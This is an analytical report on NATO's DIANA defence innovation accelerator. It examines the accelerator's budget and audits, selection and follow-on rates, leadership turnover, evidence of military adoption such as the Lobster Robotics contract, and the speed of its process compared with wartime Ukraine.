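# NATO's DIANA accelerator: assessments of its scale, speed and dual-use ethics

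## What DIANA does and the problem it was set up to solve

The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) is a NATO body that helps young technology companies find military customers. It gives them modest funding, a training programme, access to test sites, and introductions to officers, procurement officials and investors. It looks mainly for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The firms it picked for extra support in May 2026 include an American maker of portable generators that run on any fuel and an Estonian maker of water-recycling units for remote sites (NATO DIANA, 2026).

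A business accelerator is a fixed-length programme that gives young companies money, training and contacts. DIANA stays close to that model and leaves the engineering to the companies. ADS Group, the British aerospace and defence trade body, calls it "a business accelerator, rather than a technology accelerator" in *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2024).

NATO's leaders agreed to create DIANA at their Brussels summit in June 2021. According to NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2025), they wanted transatlantic cooperation on critical technologies, equipment that works across national forces, and a way to draw on civilian innovation. The last aim shaped the programme most. In fields such as artificial intelligence and biotechnology, much of the new work happens in companies and universities that have little to do with defence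 ministries. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest decision-making body, approved DIANA's charter in March 2022 according to DIANA, or on 1 April according to NATO's auditors. DIANA opened its first three competitions in June 2023, on energy resilience, secure information sharing, and sensing and surveillance. It reached full operating capability in June 2025. In DSEI Gateway's *NATO DIANA* (2025), an article from the news service of the DSEI arms fair, DIANA's then head James Appathurai explained that in practice this meant room for up to 150 companies in the next intake.

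All 32 NATO members fund DIANA. They split the cost by the formula used for NATO's common budgets, according to DIANA's accounts in NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025). The International Board of Auditors for NATO (IBAN) audits those accounts each year. A board with one representative from each member sets DIANA's direction, and a managing director runs it. The North Atlantic Council has authority over both.

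The NATO Innovation Fund has a similar purpose to DIANA but is a separate body. It is a EUR 1 billion venture capital fund that invests over 15 years and takes shares in the companies it backs, whereas DIANA gives "non-dilutive" grants, meaning it takes no shares in return. The Fund's membership also differs from DIANA's. Only 24 Allies belonged to the Fund in June 2025, and the United States, Canada and France were not among them. The Fund gives priority to companies that have been through DIANA, but only if their headquarters are in a participating country, so a startup based in the United States does not get this priority.

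### One company's path through the programme

Nearly all public information about how the programme works comes from NATO or DIANA itself. These sources are good enough for the rules and payments, since companies sign contracts on those terms, but they are a weaker basis for claims about results.

A hypothetical twelve-person company in Porto builds a sonar that finds leaks in undersea pipelines. It expects to sell the sonar to energy and water companies, but a navy worried about sabotage might also want it.

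The company enters DIANA through a challenge, a published defence or security problem that companies compete to solve. DIANA publishes a set of challenges every June. NATO (2025) listed ten for the 2026 intake, and NATO DIANA (2026) announced six for 2027, from which the Porto team picks the one on sensing and surveillance. Under DIANA's charter, a challenge should go ahead only if several Allies, or NATO itself, might well adopt the results, it serves the dual-use purpose, and the products could plausibly make money.

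According to EnSpire Oxford's *NATO Defence Innovation Accelerator (DIANA) 2027 cohort*, a notice of the current call, a company applying to DIANA must have its headquarters and main place of business in a NATO country, and nationals of NATO countries must control it and own most of it. Universities cannot apply, although many of DIANA's test sites belong to them. The notice describes the technologies DIANA wants as "dual-use and defence-first", which is broader than the charter's language suggests.

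The sonar must also be mature enough, which DIANA measures by technology readiness level (TRL). The scale runs from 1, where researchers have observed a basic principle, to 9, where the technology has been proven in operation. DIANA usually requires at least TRL 4, which for the Porto team means a sonar that finds a leak in a laboratory tank. At TRL 7, a prototype would find a leak from a boat at sea. Under an earlier notice for the *NATO DIANA UK Accelerator*, DIANA would consider less mature ideas with disruptive potential, but it no longer accepts them.

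The readiness scale measures whether a technology works, not whether anybody will buy it. A rise in readiness level, which Appathurai named as one sign of success, is therefore limited evidence that DIANA is succeeding. The rise is also partly the company's own estimate, because under the 2024 grant agreement each firm's report at the end of the first phase includes a self-assessment of its progress.

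Selection has three rounds. Evaluators score a short proposal on technical grounds, then a longer one that also covers military relevance, commercial prospects and the likelihood of adoption. Applicants who pass both rounds present to a panel online. DIANA accepted about 4% of applicants for the 2026 intake.

If the Porto company gets through, it signs a framework agreement and enters the accelerator for six months, a stage DIANA used to call Phase 1. It receives EUR 100,000. According to NATO DIANA's *DIANA Accelerator Programme*, the money arrives in full before the start and must also cover travel to up to six events. DIANA publicly describes the grant as money for further product development, but its executive told the auditors that companies would spend the Phase 1 payment mainly on taking part in the programme. The second description fits the amount better, because if the Porto firm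 spends EUR 80,000 a month, a plausible figure for twelve people, the whole grant covers about five weeks of its costs.

DIANA's network includes more than 200 test centres (laboratories, test beds and outdoor ranges). Companies compete for extra funds from a separate testing budget to use them, with no fixed sum per company. In 2024 DIANA awarded roughly EUR 1 million in total for testing. Help with testing may be worth more to a sonar maker than the grant, because a small company would struggle to arrange sea trials with naval observers by itself.

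Near the end of the six months, DIANA chooses a few companies to continue. This follow-on stage was called Phase 2, or "Grow", until 2025 and has been called Mission Track since 2026. The maximum payment is still EUR 300,000. Under the 2024 agreements, each Phase 2 company was due that amount in two halves, the second dependent on milestones. The follow-on payment is "up to" EUR 300,000 in both NATO DIANA's *How does DIANA provide funding to its innovators?* and the Mission Track terms. When NATO DIANA (2026) announced the full list of 15 companies in September, it gave the sum as a flat EUR 300,000 each.

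The test for getting in did change. In its 2024 accounts, DIANA described Phase 2 as a path for "the most promising innovators" and put commercial viability and fundraising first. Mission Track is for companies that can show "strong defence pull", meaning some armed force already wants the product, and it concentrates on getting that product into use. The timing is also more flexible. The stage lasts five to seven months, and in 2026 the first five companies started in June and the other ten in August.

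A company that completes the whole programme therefore receives at most EUR 400,000, plus any testing funds, for about a year's work. At the Porto firm's rate of spending, that would cover five months of costs.

After that, an Ally may buy the sonar. DIANA's Rapid Adoption Service helps Allies test and buy its companies' technology, but the programme doesn't guarantee an order. In 2026 DIANA also began running "Dynamic Challenges" for finished products that meet urgent needs. Companies that win these challenges skip the accelerator.

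### The valley of death

DIANA exists to ease the problem commonly called the "valley of death", the gap between a working prototype and a purchase large enough to sustain production. Many defence startups fail in this gap, often with a product that works.

Suppose a navy tries the sonar at sea in October 2027 and the officers are impressed. By then the firm has spent nearly all its research money on the prototype. In *Valley of Death*, the journalist Stew Magnuson describes the same problem in the United States, where a small firm gets a couple of million dollars, delivers what it promised, and then finds that nobody has the funds to bring the technology into service. The customer may want the technology, but the firm runs out of cash before the budget process is finished.

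That process is slow partly because ministries plan their spending well ahead. A navy that decides in October 2027 that it wants a sonar has probably settled most of its 2028 budget, and may have no money for it until 2029. Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, described a similar problem to Congress, as reported in Defense News' *If venture capital and the Pentagon can come together*. She said startups win a prototype competition and hear "Great, we love you", but then struggle to reach a program of record, a purchase with its own place in the defence budget. She partly blamed procurement officials who did not use new powers that Congress had already given them. If she is right, new rules alone will not remove the delay, because some of it comes from habit.

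The officers on the boat can praise the sonar, but they rarely control a procurement budget. For the trial to lead to a purchase, an official in the ministry must also write the device into a formal requirement, a statement of what the force needs, and then defend a budget line for it against ships and ammunition that are already funded.

Private investors could keep the company alive in the meantime, but many prefer to see a first contract before they commit. *Bridging Sectors Over the Valley of Death* (McSorley, Macenowicz et al., 2024), a paper by three DIANA lawyers and a law professor, cites evidence that private funding grows as a company moves from concept to product, and that the complexity of defence procurement deters financiers. The ministry, in turn, hesitates to depend on a supplier that may not last the year.

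*The Warfighters Pipeline* (Berkenstock and Chung, 2025) describes American companies that survive on research funding and make modest progress but never secure a substantial programme. According to *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, the gap between prototype and production has narrowed in the United States, but the strongest firms now face a second gap, between purchases that officials must approve afresh each year and a lasting place in the budget. A count of DIANA's successes therefore needs to distinguish between trials, small contracts and sustained purchases. Only the last is adoption in the full sense, meaning purchase and regular use by armed forces.

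These accounts of the mechanism are mostly American and describe one very large customer. DIANA's companies face 32 customers, most of them far smaller. McSorley and his co-authors quote the European Commission as saying that demand for defence equipment still follows national lines. A sale to the Portuguese navy would help the Porto firm sell its sonar in Norway, but Norway would still have to budget for it separately.

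### What DIANA can fix and what it cannot

DIANA can directly address the shortage of money and investors' reluctance. Its grants extend research funding by some months, and its test results give investors firmer evidence than a sales pitch. In September 2026 it also opened a screened network of 24 investors, according to *NATO DIANA launches 24-investor Capital Network for dual-use deep-tech*, a Disrupts trade article based on DIANA's announcement. It is not yet clear whether those investors will put money in before a first contract.

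DIANA can influence whether a ministry issues a requirement for a product, but it cannot issue one itself. It draws its challenges from priorities that Allies have agreed, and it brings military users into trials early so that some official may already want the product by the end of the programme. Mission Track requires such interest before entry.

DIANA cannot provide an Ally with a budget line. It does not buy equipment for armed forces, and its total budget of EUR 30 million in 2024 would not have bought much. NATO describes its purchasing body, the NATO Support and Procurement Agency, as customer-funded, so an Ally that wants the sonar must still find the money. Once the money exists, DIANA can offer a faster contract. Under the plan for the Rapid Adoption Service described by McSorley and colleagues, a company that has already won a DIANA challenge can move on to development or purchase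 contracts without a second competition. This would save time, but the service is optional for every Ally, and an Ally without a budget line could not sign a contract.

This division of labour makes DIANA harder to judge. If the Porto firm builds an excellent sonar but goes bankrupt in 2028, a finance department in Lisbon may be at fault. But DIANA's founders knew how defence ministries buy things, and the charter allows a challenge only where there is a strong prospect of adoption, so it is fair to ask how often adoption follows.

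Critics make three main complaints about DIANA. They say its money is too little and too thinly spread to change a company's prospects. They also say the route from its programme to military use is too slow, especially now that the war in Ukraine has shortened the wait people consider reasonable. Their third complaint is ethical. They argue that DIANA draws civilian startups and universities into military work, including military AI, on terms that have not had enough scrutiny.

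## What the audits and budgets show about DIANA's scale

The complaint that DIANA's money is too little and too thinly spread is the easiest of the three to check, because NATO publishes yearly reports by auditors who are independent of DIANA. The latest available audit covers 2024, when DIANA had a budget of EUR 30 million and spent EUR 24.5 million, up from EUR 9.4 million in 2023. DIANA ended 2024 with 65 people, according to the accounts that NATO released in November 2025. Only 37 held regular NATO civilian posts, and most of the others were temporary staff, contractors or people on loan from national governments.

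### Where the money went

In 2024, roughly 47% of DIANA's expenses, or EUR 11.4 million, reached companies: EUR 7.4 million in Phase 1 grants, EUR 3 million in Phase 2 funding and about EUR 1 million for testing. Personnel cost EUR 7.7 million, another 31%. The rest covered items such as software, travel, consultants and running the programme.

Even 47% is a little flattering. The Phase 1 grants that DIANA awarded in 2024 were for the 2025 cohort of 73 companies, whereas its staff spent much of 2024 working with the first cohort of 44. Counting EUR 4.4 million for those 44 instead brings the share down to about 39%. (The auditors counted 74 grant agreements and DIANA counted 73 companies. Neither explains the difference.)

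The headline budget overstates what startups receive. But a share of this size is less worrying for an accelerator than for a body that only gives grants, because companies also come for training, mentors and introductions, and much of the cost of providing these appears in the accounts as salaries. DIANA was also still recruiting and opening offices in 2024.

DIANA also had about EUR 5.3 million of its 2024 budget left at the end of the year. Of that, EUR 3.2 million was not committed to contracts, including EUR 2.9 million that belonged to the programme itself, enough for nearly ten more Phase 2 awards. Allies let DIANA keep the money for later use. At least in 2024, then, a lack of money was not the reason the follow-on stage was limited to ten companies.

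DIANA called EUR 50 million from Allies for 2025, two thirds more than its 2024 budget. *NATO tech accelerator hires new interim managing director amid shakeup* (Sraders, 2025) also put DIANA's annual budget at EUR 50 million. The totals for 2026 and 2027 do not appear to be public. *Romania strengthens position in NATO's innovation network* (Romania Insider, 2026) reported that DIANA's board had approved the 2027 budget by early June 2026, but focused on the budget's inclusion of five new Romanian test centres.

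DIANA's 2025 budget of EUR 50 million is small by NATO's standards. Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO agrees to nearly $3B military budget for 2026* put the alliance's shared civil budget for 2026 at EUR 528.2 million and its military budget at EUR 2.42 billion. DIANA's budget is less than 2% of the two combined.

### How many companies get in, and how many continue

| Cohort | Applications | Admitted | Admission rate | Follow-on places | Share continuing |
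|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (chosen in 2023) | about 1,300 | 44 | 3.4% | 10 | 23% |
| 2025 | over 2,600 | 73 | 2.8% | 15 | 21% |
| 2026 | 3,680 | 150 | 4.1% | 15 | 10% |

These numbers come from DIANA, directly or through outlets that repeated its announcements. The applicant figure for the first cohort is the roughest. For 2025, COVE's *NATO DIANA Announces 15 Innovators to Move Forward to Next Phase* gives the number of proposals, while DSEI Gateway's *NATO DIANA downselects record number of companies for 2026* (2025) gives the number of applicants, and one company may be able to submit several proposals. Small differences between the admission rates therefore mean little.

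The change in the last column is too large to explain that way. DIANA doubled its intake in 2026 but kept the follow-on stage at 15 companies, so a company's chance of continuing fell from about one in five to one in ten. Getting into the programme became somewhat easier, because places rose by 105% while applications rose by roughly 40%.

Phase 1 grants for 150 companies cost EUR 15 million, about twice as much as for the 2025 cohort, while the follow-on stage still costs at most EUR 4.5 million. If DIANA's total budget in 2026 was again about EUR 50 million, these grants and the follow-on stage would make up to 39% of it, not counting any money for testing.

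This is fairly good evidence for the "thinly spread" half of the complaint. To keep the 2025 proportion, DIANA would have needed about 30 follow-on places, at an extra cost of EUR 4.5 million or less. An organisation with a budget of EUR 50 million could probably have afforded that. Few companies may have been able to show the military demand that Mission Track requires, in which case a longer list would only have added weaker candidates. DIANA may also have lacked the staff to work closely with 30 companies. Its workforce had grown to about 90 by the summer of 2026, according to NATO's job advertisement *Managing Director DIANA*, but the number of companies had grown much more.

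The 15 places also leave out some of DIANA's newer activity. In July 2026, DIANA chose ten companies with AI and other software for a separate challenge, according to Halldale Group's *NATO Selects Ten Companies for Decision Challenge* (2026). Those ten are not part of the 150.

DIANA tends to name its cohorts in December. Sprenger (2023) reported the first selection on 1 December 2023 in *NATO picks first flock of startup pitches in push for fresh tech*, and DIANA announced the 2026 cohort on 10 December 2025. It had apparently not named the 2027 cohort by 5 December 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the intake will stay at 150.

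### How DIANA compares with other funders

The NATO Innovation Fund's EUR 1 billion over 15 years averages about EUR 67 million a year, somewhat more than DIANA's 2025 budget. But the Fund aims to make a profit, and it can invest a large sum in one company.

The gap with the European Union is wider. *NATO Defense Innovation and Deep Tech* (Jorge Ricart, 2023) puts the EU's Defence Innovation Scheme at nearly EUR 2 billion for 2021 to 2027, or around EUR 285 million a year. That is more than five times the amount DIANA requested from Allies for 2025.

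Another of her figures makes DIANA look larger. The European Defence Fund, the EU's main programme for defence research and development, has EUR 7.9 billion for the same seven years. About a third of that is for research and innovation, and only 4 to 8% of that third goes to emerging and disruptive technologies such as AI and quantum devices. That is EUR 15 to 30 million a year, less than DIANA's budget. DIANA therefore looks tiny beside European defence research as a whole but quite substantial beside the Fund's spending on the newest technologies. These figures are plans from 2023 and count research projects that may involve large established firms, so they are a poor guide to what a startup could expect from either source.

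Private investment is far larger than all of these. Investors put a record USD 8.7 billion into European deep tech startups in defence, security and resilience in 2025, up 55% from 2024, according to the NATO Innovation Fund (2026). Deep tech means technology that rests on new science or engineering and takes a lot of time and money to develop. DIANA's payments to its whole 2026 cohort come to about EUR 20 million. The grant is too small to change a company's prospects, so if a DIANA place does change them, it is probably because it helps the company reach investors and military customers.

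### Were Allies readier to reorganise than to pay?

Jorge Ricart, a policy analyst at Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, wrote her assessment for the think tank Carnegie Europe in August 2023, two months after DIANA opened its first challenges. She argued that Allies were increasingly willing to organise around deep tech, but that their willingness to pay for it lagged.

Most Allies had offered test centres or accelerator sites. Offering a laboratory is fairly easy and may bring business to the host country. Funding deep tech is harder because the sums are large and the returns are uncertain. She also pointed out that success would depend on contracts from national ministries.

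Allies raised DIANA's budget from EUR 30 million to EUR 50 million in a single year, and by the end of 2024 they had already paid EUR 24.4 million of their 2025 contributions. Jorge Ricart counted 11 accelerator sites and 91 test centres in 2023. For the 2026 cohort, DIANA had 16 sites and more than 200 test centres. The budget and the network have both grown quickly, neither clearly faster than the other.

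The accounts also partly support her. DIANA ran on a loan from NATO's military budget in 2023, before regular contributions arrived. In 2024 it asked Allies for EUR 10 million to cover 2023 costs, and by December they still owed EUR 5.6 million of that, plus EUR 1.7 million for 2024. The accounts do not name the countries that were late. Slow payment is common in international organisations, so it is weak evidence of reluctance.

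The later budgets mostly count against a narrow version of her claim, that Allies would not pay for DIANA. They cannot settle the broader version, which concerns what governments spend on the technologies afterwards, because an Ally could easily afford its share of EUR 50 million and still never buy a product from the programme.

She also worried that countries with advanced industries would benefit more than others. According to DSEI Gateway, the 2026 cohort has companies from 24 of the 32 Allies, so eight have none even in the largest intake so far. This fits her worry, but it is weak evidence without the number of applicants from each country.

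### What the auditors criticised

The auditors gave DIANA's 2024 accounts an unqualified opinion, the most favourable of the four they can issue. This means they considered the accounts a fair picture of DIANA's finances and found nothing that made them believe DIANA had used funds improperly or broken the rules. They gave the 2023 accounts the same opinion.

Both opinions apply to corrected accounts. DIANA's first version of its 2024 accounts listed about EUR 10 million in loan proceeds that it had not received that year. For 2023, it misclassified a loan of EUR 22 million, according to NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2023 Financial Statements* (2025). The auditors have found material misstatements, meaning errors big enough to mislead a reader, in every year's accounts since 2022. The two loan errors were errors of presentation, and the auditors reported no missing money. Other NATO bodies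 were also resubmitting accounts more often. Still, DIANA promised better year-end checks after the 2023 audit and gave almost the same answer after the next one.

The criticism of how DIANA pays companies is more serious. The auditors found that DIANA paid out Phase 1 and Phase 2 money in advance without asking for financial reports on how companies spent it. The agreements had no audit clause, so DIANA had not secured the right to inspect companies' books. Its staff followed technical progress but left companies to make sure they spent the money properly.

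Funding for tests had stricter rules, but DIANA did not enforce them. Companies were supposed to send proof that they had paid for their tests. Instead, they sent their own invoices to DIANA, for exactly the amounts in the funding agreements. If the Porto firm had received EUR 40,000 for a sea trial that cost EUR 25,000, DIANA could not have detected the difference from those invoices.

The auditors warned that these gaps raised the risk of misuse and fraud, though they reported no cases of either. They described the lack of financial checks as non-compliance with NATO's financial rules, but said it did not affect their favourable opinion on compliance. These statements are hard to reconcile, but the auditors probably saw no sign of improper spending while recognising that DIANA would have struggled to detect it.

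DIANA accepted the recommendations on grants, with one large exception. It agreed to require and review financial reports and to make a company's place in the programme depend on them, but it refused to split the Phase 1 grant into instalments. It argued that companies use this money mainly to take part in the programme, that it tracks their participation closely and can expel those that don't take part, and that only companies that perform well can compete for Phase 2. Phase 2 already pays in two parts.

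This is a reasonable position for a grant of EUR 100,000. DIANA exists partly because slow public funding puts small companies out of business, and holding back half of a small grant until a financial report is approved would recreate that problem on a smaller scale. But under the grant agreement, companies are also expected to work on their product, and an attendance record cannot show whether they spent any of the money on that.

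Most of the auditors' other proposals would not slow payment. An audit clause requires nothing from a company on the day it signs, and a report after six months comes long after the money has arrived. DIANA's written reply did not specifically mention the audit clause. For testing, DIANA explained that it had treated a company's own invoice as proof of payment if it had also accepted the test report. A test report is good evidence that a test took place, but not of its cost.

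The auditors examined DIANA's accounts and its compliance with financial and staff rules. Even complete paperwork would not answer the most important questions, which are whether the technology worked and whether anybody adopted it. A receipt from a test centre, for example, would prove that the Porto firm had paid for a trial, but not that the sonar found the leak or that a navy later bought one.

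### Hiring and leadership

The remaining criticism from NATO's auditors concerned recruitment. They examined 39 hiring decisions and found that four temporary staff had voted, against DIANA's rules, on panels that led to 14 appointments. DIANA had also used temporary and seconded staff as challenge managers, the officials who run each competition, although its charter reserves those jobs for regular NATO civilians.

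DIANA replied that when it became a NATO body in July 2023, its managing director was its only regular NATO civilian, and the rest of the staff still had to be hired. It added that its first two challenge managers were temporary or seconded, and that the 2023 challenges could not have gone ahead without them. This is a good defence for the early months but a weaker one for late 2024. DIANA says it has used only regular staff as voting panel members since January 2025, but the auditors maintained their criticism.

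DIANA has also had no permanent head for well over a year. Its managing director, Deeph Chana, left quietly in June 2025, and James Appathurai became interim head on 1 July, as Sraders reported for the startup news site Sifted. Three of the NATO Innovation Fund's five original partners had left by then.

Jyoti Hirani-Driver, DIANA's chief operating officer since January 2024 according to Defence IQ's *Jyoti Hirani-Driver*, is now its acting head. The Brussels Times' *NATO and Ukraine deepen tech ties, citing lessons from wartime innovation* (2026) reported that she still held the post on 29 October 2026, when DIANA signed a cooperation agreement with Ukraine. NATO had advertised the permanent job that summer and planned to interview candidates in October. The first challenge the advertisement lists for the new managing director is getting more armed forces to adopt what DIANA's companies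 make.

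## What contracts, company accounts and the Ukraine war show about speed

No adoption rate for DIANA's companies appears to be public. The closest figure comes from NATO, which reported in an early 2026 article on the start of the 2026 programme that more than 25 companies had seen their technologies "adopted by Allies or tested in operational environments".

This figure is almost useless for judging adoption because it combines companies whose products were adopted with those whose products were only tested. The 2026 cohort had only just started, so nearly all of these companies must come from the 117 in the first two cohorts. NATO's claim would be true whether armed forces had adopted products from 20 of them, about 17% of the 117, or from only two, under 2%, and tested the rest. DIANA also arranges operational tests itself, so a count of tests partly measures DIANA's own activity. NATO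 gave no breakdown, and there seems to be no newer count.

In November 2025, Thomas McSorley, DIANA's general counsel, said in Innovation Origins' *DIANA aims to convert European innovations into military capability* (2025) that participating startups' defence revenues had grown 29% over the previous year. He said their fundraising had also grown, and that several companies from the first cohort had won major contracts or opened new production facilities. The 29% is hard to interpret without a starting figure, since a firm with EUR 50,000 of defence sales would need only EUR 14,500 more to match it. Governments were also raising their defence budgets at the time, so many of these companies would probably have sold more even without DIANA.

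In October 2025, DSEI Gateway asked James Appathurai, then DIANA's interim head, about the concern that DIANA had not brought enough new technology to market and into users' hands. He replied that governments had signed a range of contracts with DIANA's companies, and that large defence contractors had bought some of the companies or begun working with them. His measures of success included "accelerating the rate at which companies get contracts" and DIANA's reputation as the first place to go for defence innovation.

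The rate of contracts is a good measure, and DIANA could publish it. Reputation is a much weaker measure, since an accelerator can become well known without its companies selling anything. He named only one company in his reply, Lobster Robotics.

### Lobster Robotics

Lobster Robotics, a startup in Delft, makes an underwater drone called the Scout that maps the seabed in high resolution. It worked only for the offshore wind industry until it found DIANA's 2023 challenge on sensing and surveillance, which described a problem it was already trying to solve for civilian customers. DIANA chose it for the first cohort that December, and it spent six months at an incubator in Estonia. In September 2024, *NATO shepherds 10 firms whose tech could help the alliance* (Albon, 2024) listed it among the ten companies that continued to Phase 2. It finished the programme in February 2025.

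On 24 June 2025, during the NATO summit in The Hague, Lobster signed a prototyping contract with the Dutch Ministry of Defence. NATO DIANA's *DIANA innovator Lobster Robotics and Dutch Ministry of Defence pave the way* (2025) sets out the terms. The ministry tests the Scout, and Lobster uses the feedback to adapt it for military use. Within 15 to 20 months, the navy should have underwater drones that work alongside its crewed vessels, and Lobster should have a version to sell on the defence market. The announcements don't include the contract's value or the number of drones.

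Descriptions of this contract vary widely. DIANA called it "a concrete adoption outcome" in *DIANA at the NATO Summit* (2025). The trade magazine Hydro International went further, calling the navy the drone's launch customer under the headline *Dutch navy adopts AUV tech from Lobster Robotics*. The ministry was more careful in *Imminent release of a military-grade version of underwater drone "Scout"* (2025). It wrote that the navy was eager to deploy the drone and that this gave Lobster the chance to develop a military version, so that version did not exist yet. Tringham's article for the defence publisher Janes, *Lobster Robotics to develop militarised version of Scout AUV for Dutch navy*, called the deal a co-operation agreement.

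The careful descriptions are accurate, because a prototype contract funds a test of whether a product suits the navy, which may still decide that it doesn't. Two months later, another company, Blueye Robotics, and a local partner won a contract that comes closer to adoption. It was an order to supply the Dutch navy with remotely operated underwater vehicles for use by military engineers and mine countermeasure teams. They won it in a competitive tender, according to the company's own announcement, *Blueye Robotics awarded contract to deliver underwater ROVs* (Ryggen, 2025).

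Lobster may also receive a further order. The 15 to 20 months end between late September 2026 and late February 2027, so the navy could be close to a decision. English-language coverage does not make clear whether the navy has already ordered more drones.

DIANA appears to have helped Lobster win the contract. Stephan Rutten, Lobster's chief executive, said that the company could not have won it without DIANA. His statement appeared on DIANA's website, where praise from participants is to be expected, but it fits the facts. Lobster had no defence business before the challenge, and had a defence ministry as a customer four months after the programme. The case is therefore decent evidence that DIANA can introduce a civilian company to a military customer. It is weaker evidence that DIANA can open foreign markets, because the customer was Lobster's own government.

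It is also not very fast. The contract came 24 months after DIANA opened the challenge. If the navy gets its drones on schedule, the process from challenge to delivery will have taken 39 to 44 months.

### What companies say

The news service Science|Business interviewed three companies in December 2025, just after DIANA chose them for the 2026 cohort. All three cared more about access than about the EUR 100,000.

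Testnor, a Norwegian company that helps clients test technology in Arctic conditions, hoped DIANA would be a "door opener" to military users. It also valued NATO's vetting, which would help customers trust it. It expected to spend much of the grant on travel between the Arctic and its accelerator in London. PeK Automotive, a Slovenian maker of agricultural robots that now develops an uncrewed delivery vehicle, wanted to meet investors. Two Slovenian banks had closed its accounts when it started its defence line. Fossa Systems, a Spanish satellite company, said the money was not "very relevant" at its stage and hoped that contacts with defence ministries would lead to long-term contracts. Its chief executive, Julian Fernandez, said gaining access was only the first step and "a big process" would follow.

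These interviews are good evidence of why companies apply, but they cannot show whether DIANA works, because none of the three had started the programme. DIANA may help a company like Fossa reach more customers, but it can hardly be credited with bringing Fossa into the defence sector, which already provided about 80% of its revenue.

JET Connectivity, a British communications company, had already been through DIANA's first phase when it praised the programme in June 2026, and had just become one of the first five companies in Mission Track, the follow-on stage. In Wired-Gov's *A UK Perspective on NATO DIANA's Mission Track Programme* (2026), JET's managers said that visiting a 5G and 6G test centre in Finland and working with mentors from NATO and the Finnish Defence Forces had moved the company's product plans forward. This is more specific than the usual thanks, but JET was about to receive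 more money from DIANA and still needed its introductions, so it had good reasons to speak well of the programme.

The 92 companies from the first two cohorts that did not continue to Phase 2 would be the most useful sources. They know whether six months of training and introductions led to anything, and they have less to gain from flattering DIANA. No systematic survey of them appears to be public.

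Price (2025), *Accelerating Innovation Throughout NATO*, is a short Canadian policy paper written for Triple Helix and published with the Canadian Global Affairs Institute. Price, an undergraduate at Carleton University, was mostly enthusiastic and called DIANA a "shining star", but reported that it had launched its network of test centres too early and that until recently some centres did not know they belonged to it. If so, the number of centres, which DIANA often quotes, overstated the help a company could get. Price gave no source or number for this claim, so it is best treated as a sign of a possible problem.

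He also complained that each accelerator site had only about five companies, too few to make the trip worthwhile for mentors, who were unpaid volunteers. He recommended eight to ten. DIANA now has 150 companies across 16 sites, or about nine per site, which is within the range he recommended.

Price's broadest criticism was of Canada's procurement system, over which DIANA has little power. He described it as slow and quick to punish failure. Officials can avoid having to explain a failed purchase by not buying unproven products. Price also warned that equipment can be obsolete by the time it reaches its users.

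### Fourteen months, and the comparison with Ukraine

The 2026 cohort offers the clearest view of how long DIANA's own process takes.

| Date | Step | Months since the call opened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | Call for proposals opens | 0 |
| 11 July 2025 | Call closes | 1 |
| 10 December 2025 | DIANA names 150 companies | 6 |
| 21–22 January 2026 | Programme starts | 7½ |
| June 2026 | First five companies enter Mission Track | 12 |
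| August 2026 | Last ten companies enter Mission Track | 14 |
| January–March 2027 | Last ten due to finish | 19–21 |

The last ten companies thus waited about 14 months to begin the stage focused on military use. Nothing in the programme prevents an Ally from buying from a company sooner, but a ministry that waits for the end of Mission Track will decide more than a year and a half after DIANA published the problem.

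DIANA spent five of those months choosing among the proposals after the call closed. This is the easiest part to shorten because reading proposals faster mostly requires more evaluators, while testing a sonar properly takes time at sea.

The war in Ukraine makes this schedule look slow. Another Janes article, Cowan's *NATO's DIANA plans to double innovation competitions, seeking dual-use advantages*, described DIANA as trying to keep up with the war's lessons. The Ukrainian defence ministry claims "unique experience in rapidly developing, testing, and improving technologies", but doesn't say how long an update usually takes. As a hypothetical example, a Ukrainian drone team that needed six weeks to replace a radio that Russian forces had learned to jam could do so ten times in 14 months.

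The comparison is unfair to DIANA, though. The drone team is updating a product that soldiers already use, while DIANA is looking for products that armed forces do not use yet, often from companies that have never sold to them. It would be fairer to compare DIANA's speed with how long Ukraine takes to get from an unknown company's laboratory prototype to a first order. Ukrainian units also have urgent needs and get immediate results from the battlefield. A navy at peace has neither, and has more reason to insist on safety checks before it buys. Many of DIANA's products also face no opponent who adapts to them, so a water-recycling unit, for example, will still be useful two years later.

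The comparison is fairer for drones, radios and other equipment that an enemy tries to defeat. If DIANA describes a jamming problem in June 2025, the jammers may have changed by the time a company finishes in early 2027. NATO's leaders have conceded that companies develop new products faster than Allies can buy them and put them to use.

NATO can move faster when the products already exist. It launched its Drone Edge initiative in July 2026 and opened a marketplace for counter-drone equipment under it four months later, on 5 November, according to NATO (2026). Großwald's *NATO Opens a Counter-Drone Marketplace* (2026) reports that Allies can buy 16 systems from five firms there without another tender. But one of the five is Northrop Grumman, a large American contractor with little need for an accelerator, and being listed does not guarantee a firm any orders.

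In October 2026, DIANA signed a memorandum of understanding with Ukraine, its first with a country outside the alliance. The firmest promise in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and NATO DIANA sign a memorandum to deepen defense innovation cooperation* (2026) is additional funding for joint projects, but the ministry named no sum, date or number of projects. The Brussels Times reported that DIANA will also help Ukrainian companies understand NATO's requirements and look for places to test their products.

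Hirani-Driver, DIANA's acting head, called the memorandum "a beginning", which seems about right, since most of its other benefits are still only hoped for. The ministry expects the memorandum to contribute to a shared catalogue of technologies, with test results for drones, radars and electronic warfare equipment. It also wants Ukraine's combat experience to influence DIANA's choice of challenges, and hopes for joint competitions and testing in Ukraine. Testing there could be very valuable to a drone company, which would quickly learn whether its product survives real jamming. But the announcement does not establish that DIANA's companies can now test in Ukraine, or that Ukrainian companies can enter DIANA's ordinary programme, which requires headquarters in a NATO country.

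### The Rapid Adoption Service and the 24-month target

DIANA's main remedy for slow purchases is the Rapid Adoption Service. Suppose the Portuguese navy wants to try the Porto firm's sonar. It opts in to the service and provides the money. DIANA's lawyers and commercial staff help it write a specification, and DIANA then awards a research or prototype contract on Portugal's behalf. If the prototype works, Portugal can move to production without a new competition, buying directly or through a NATO procurement agency. Norway could join the arrangement later.

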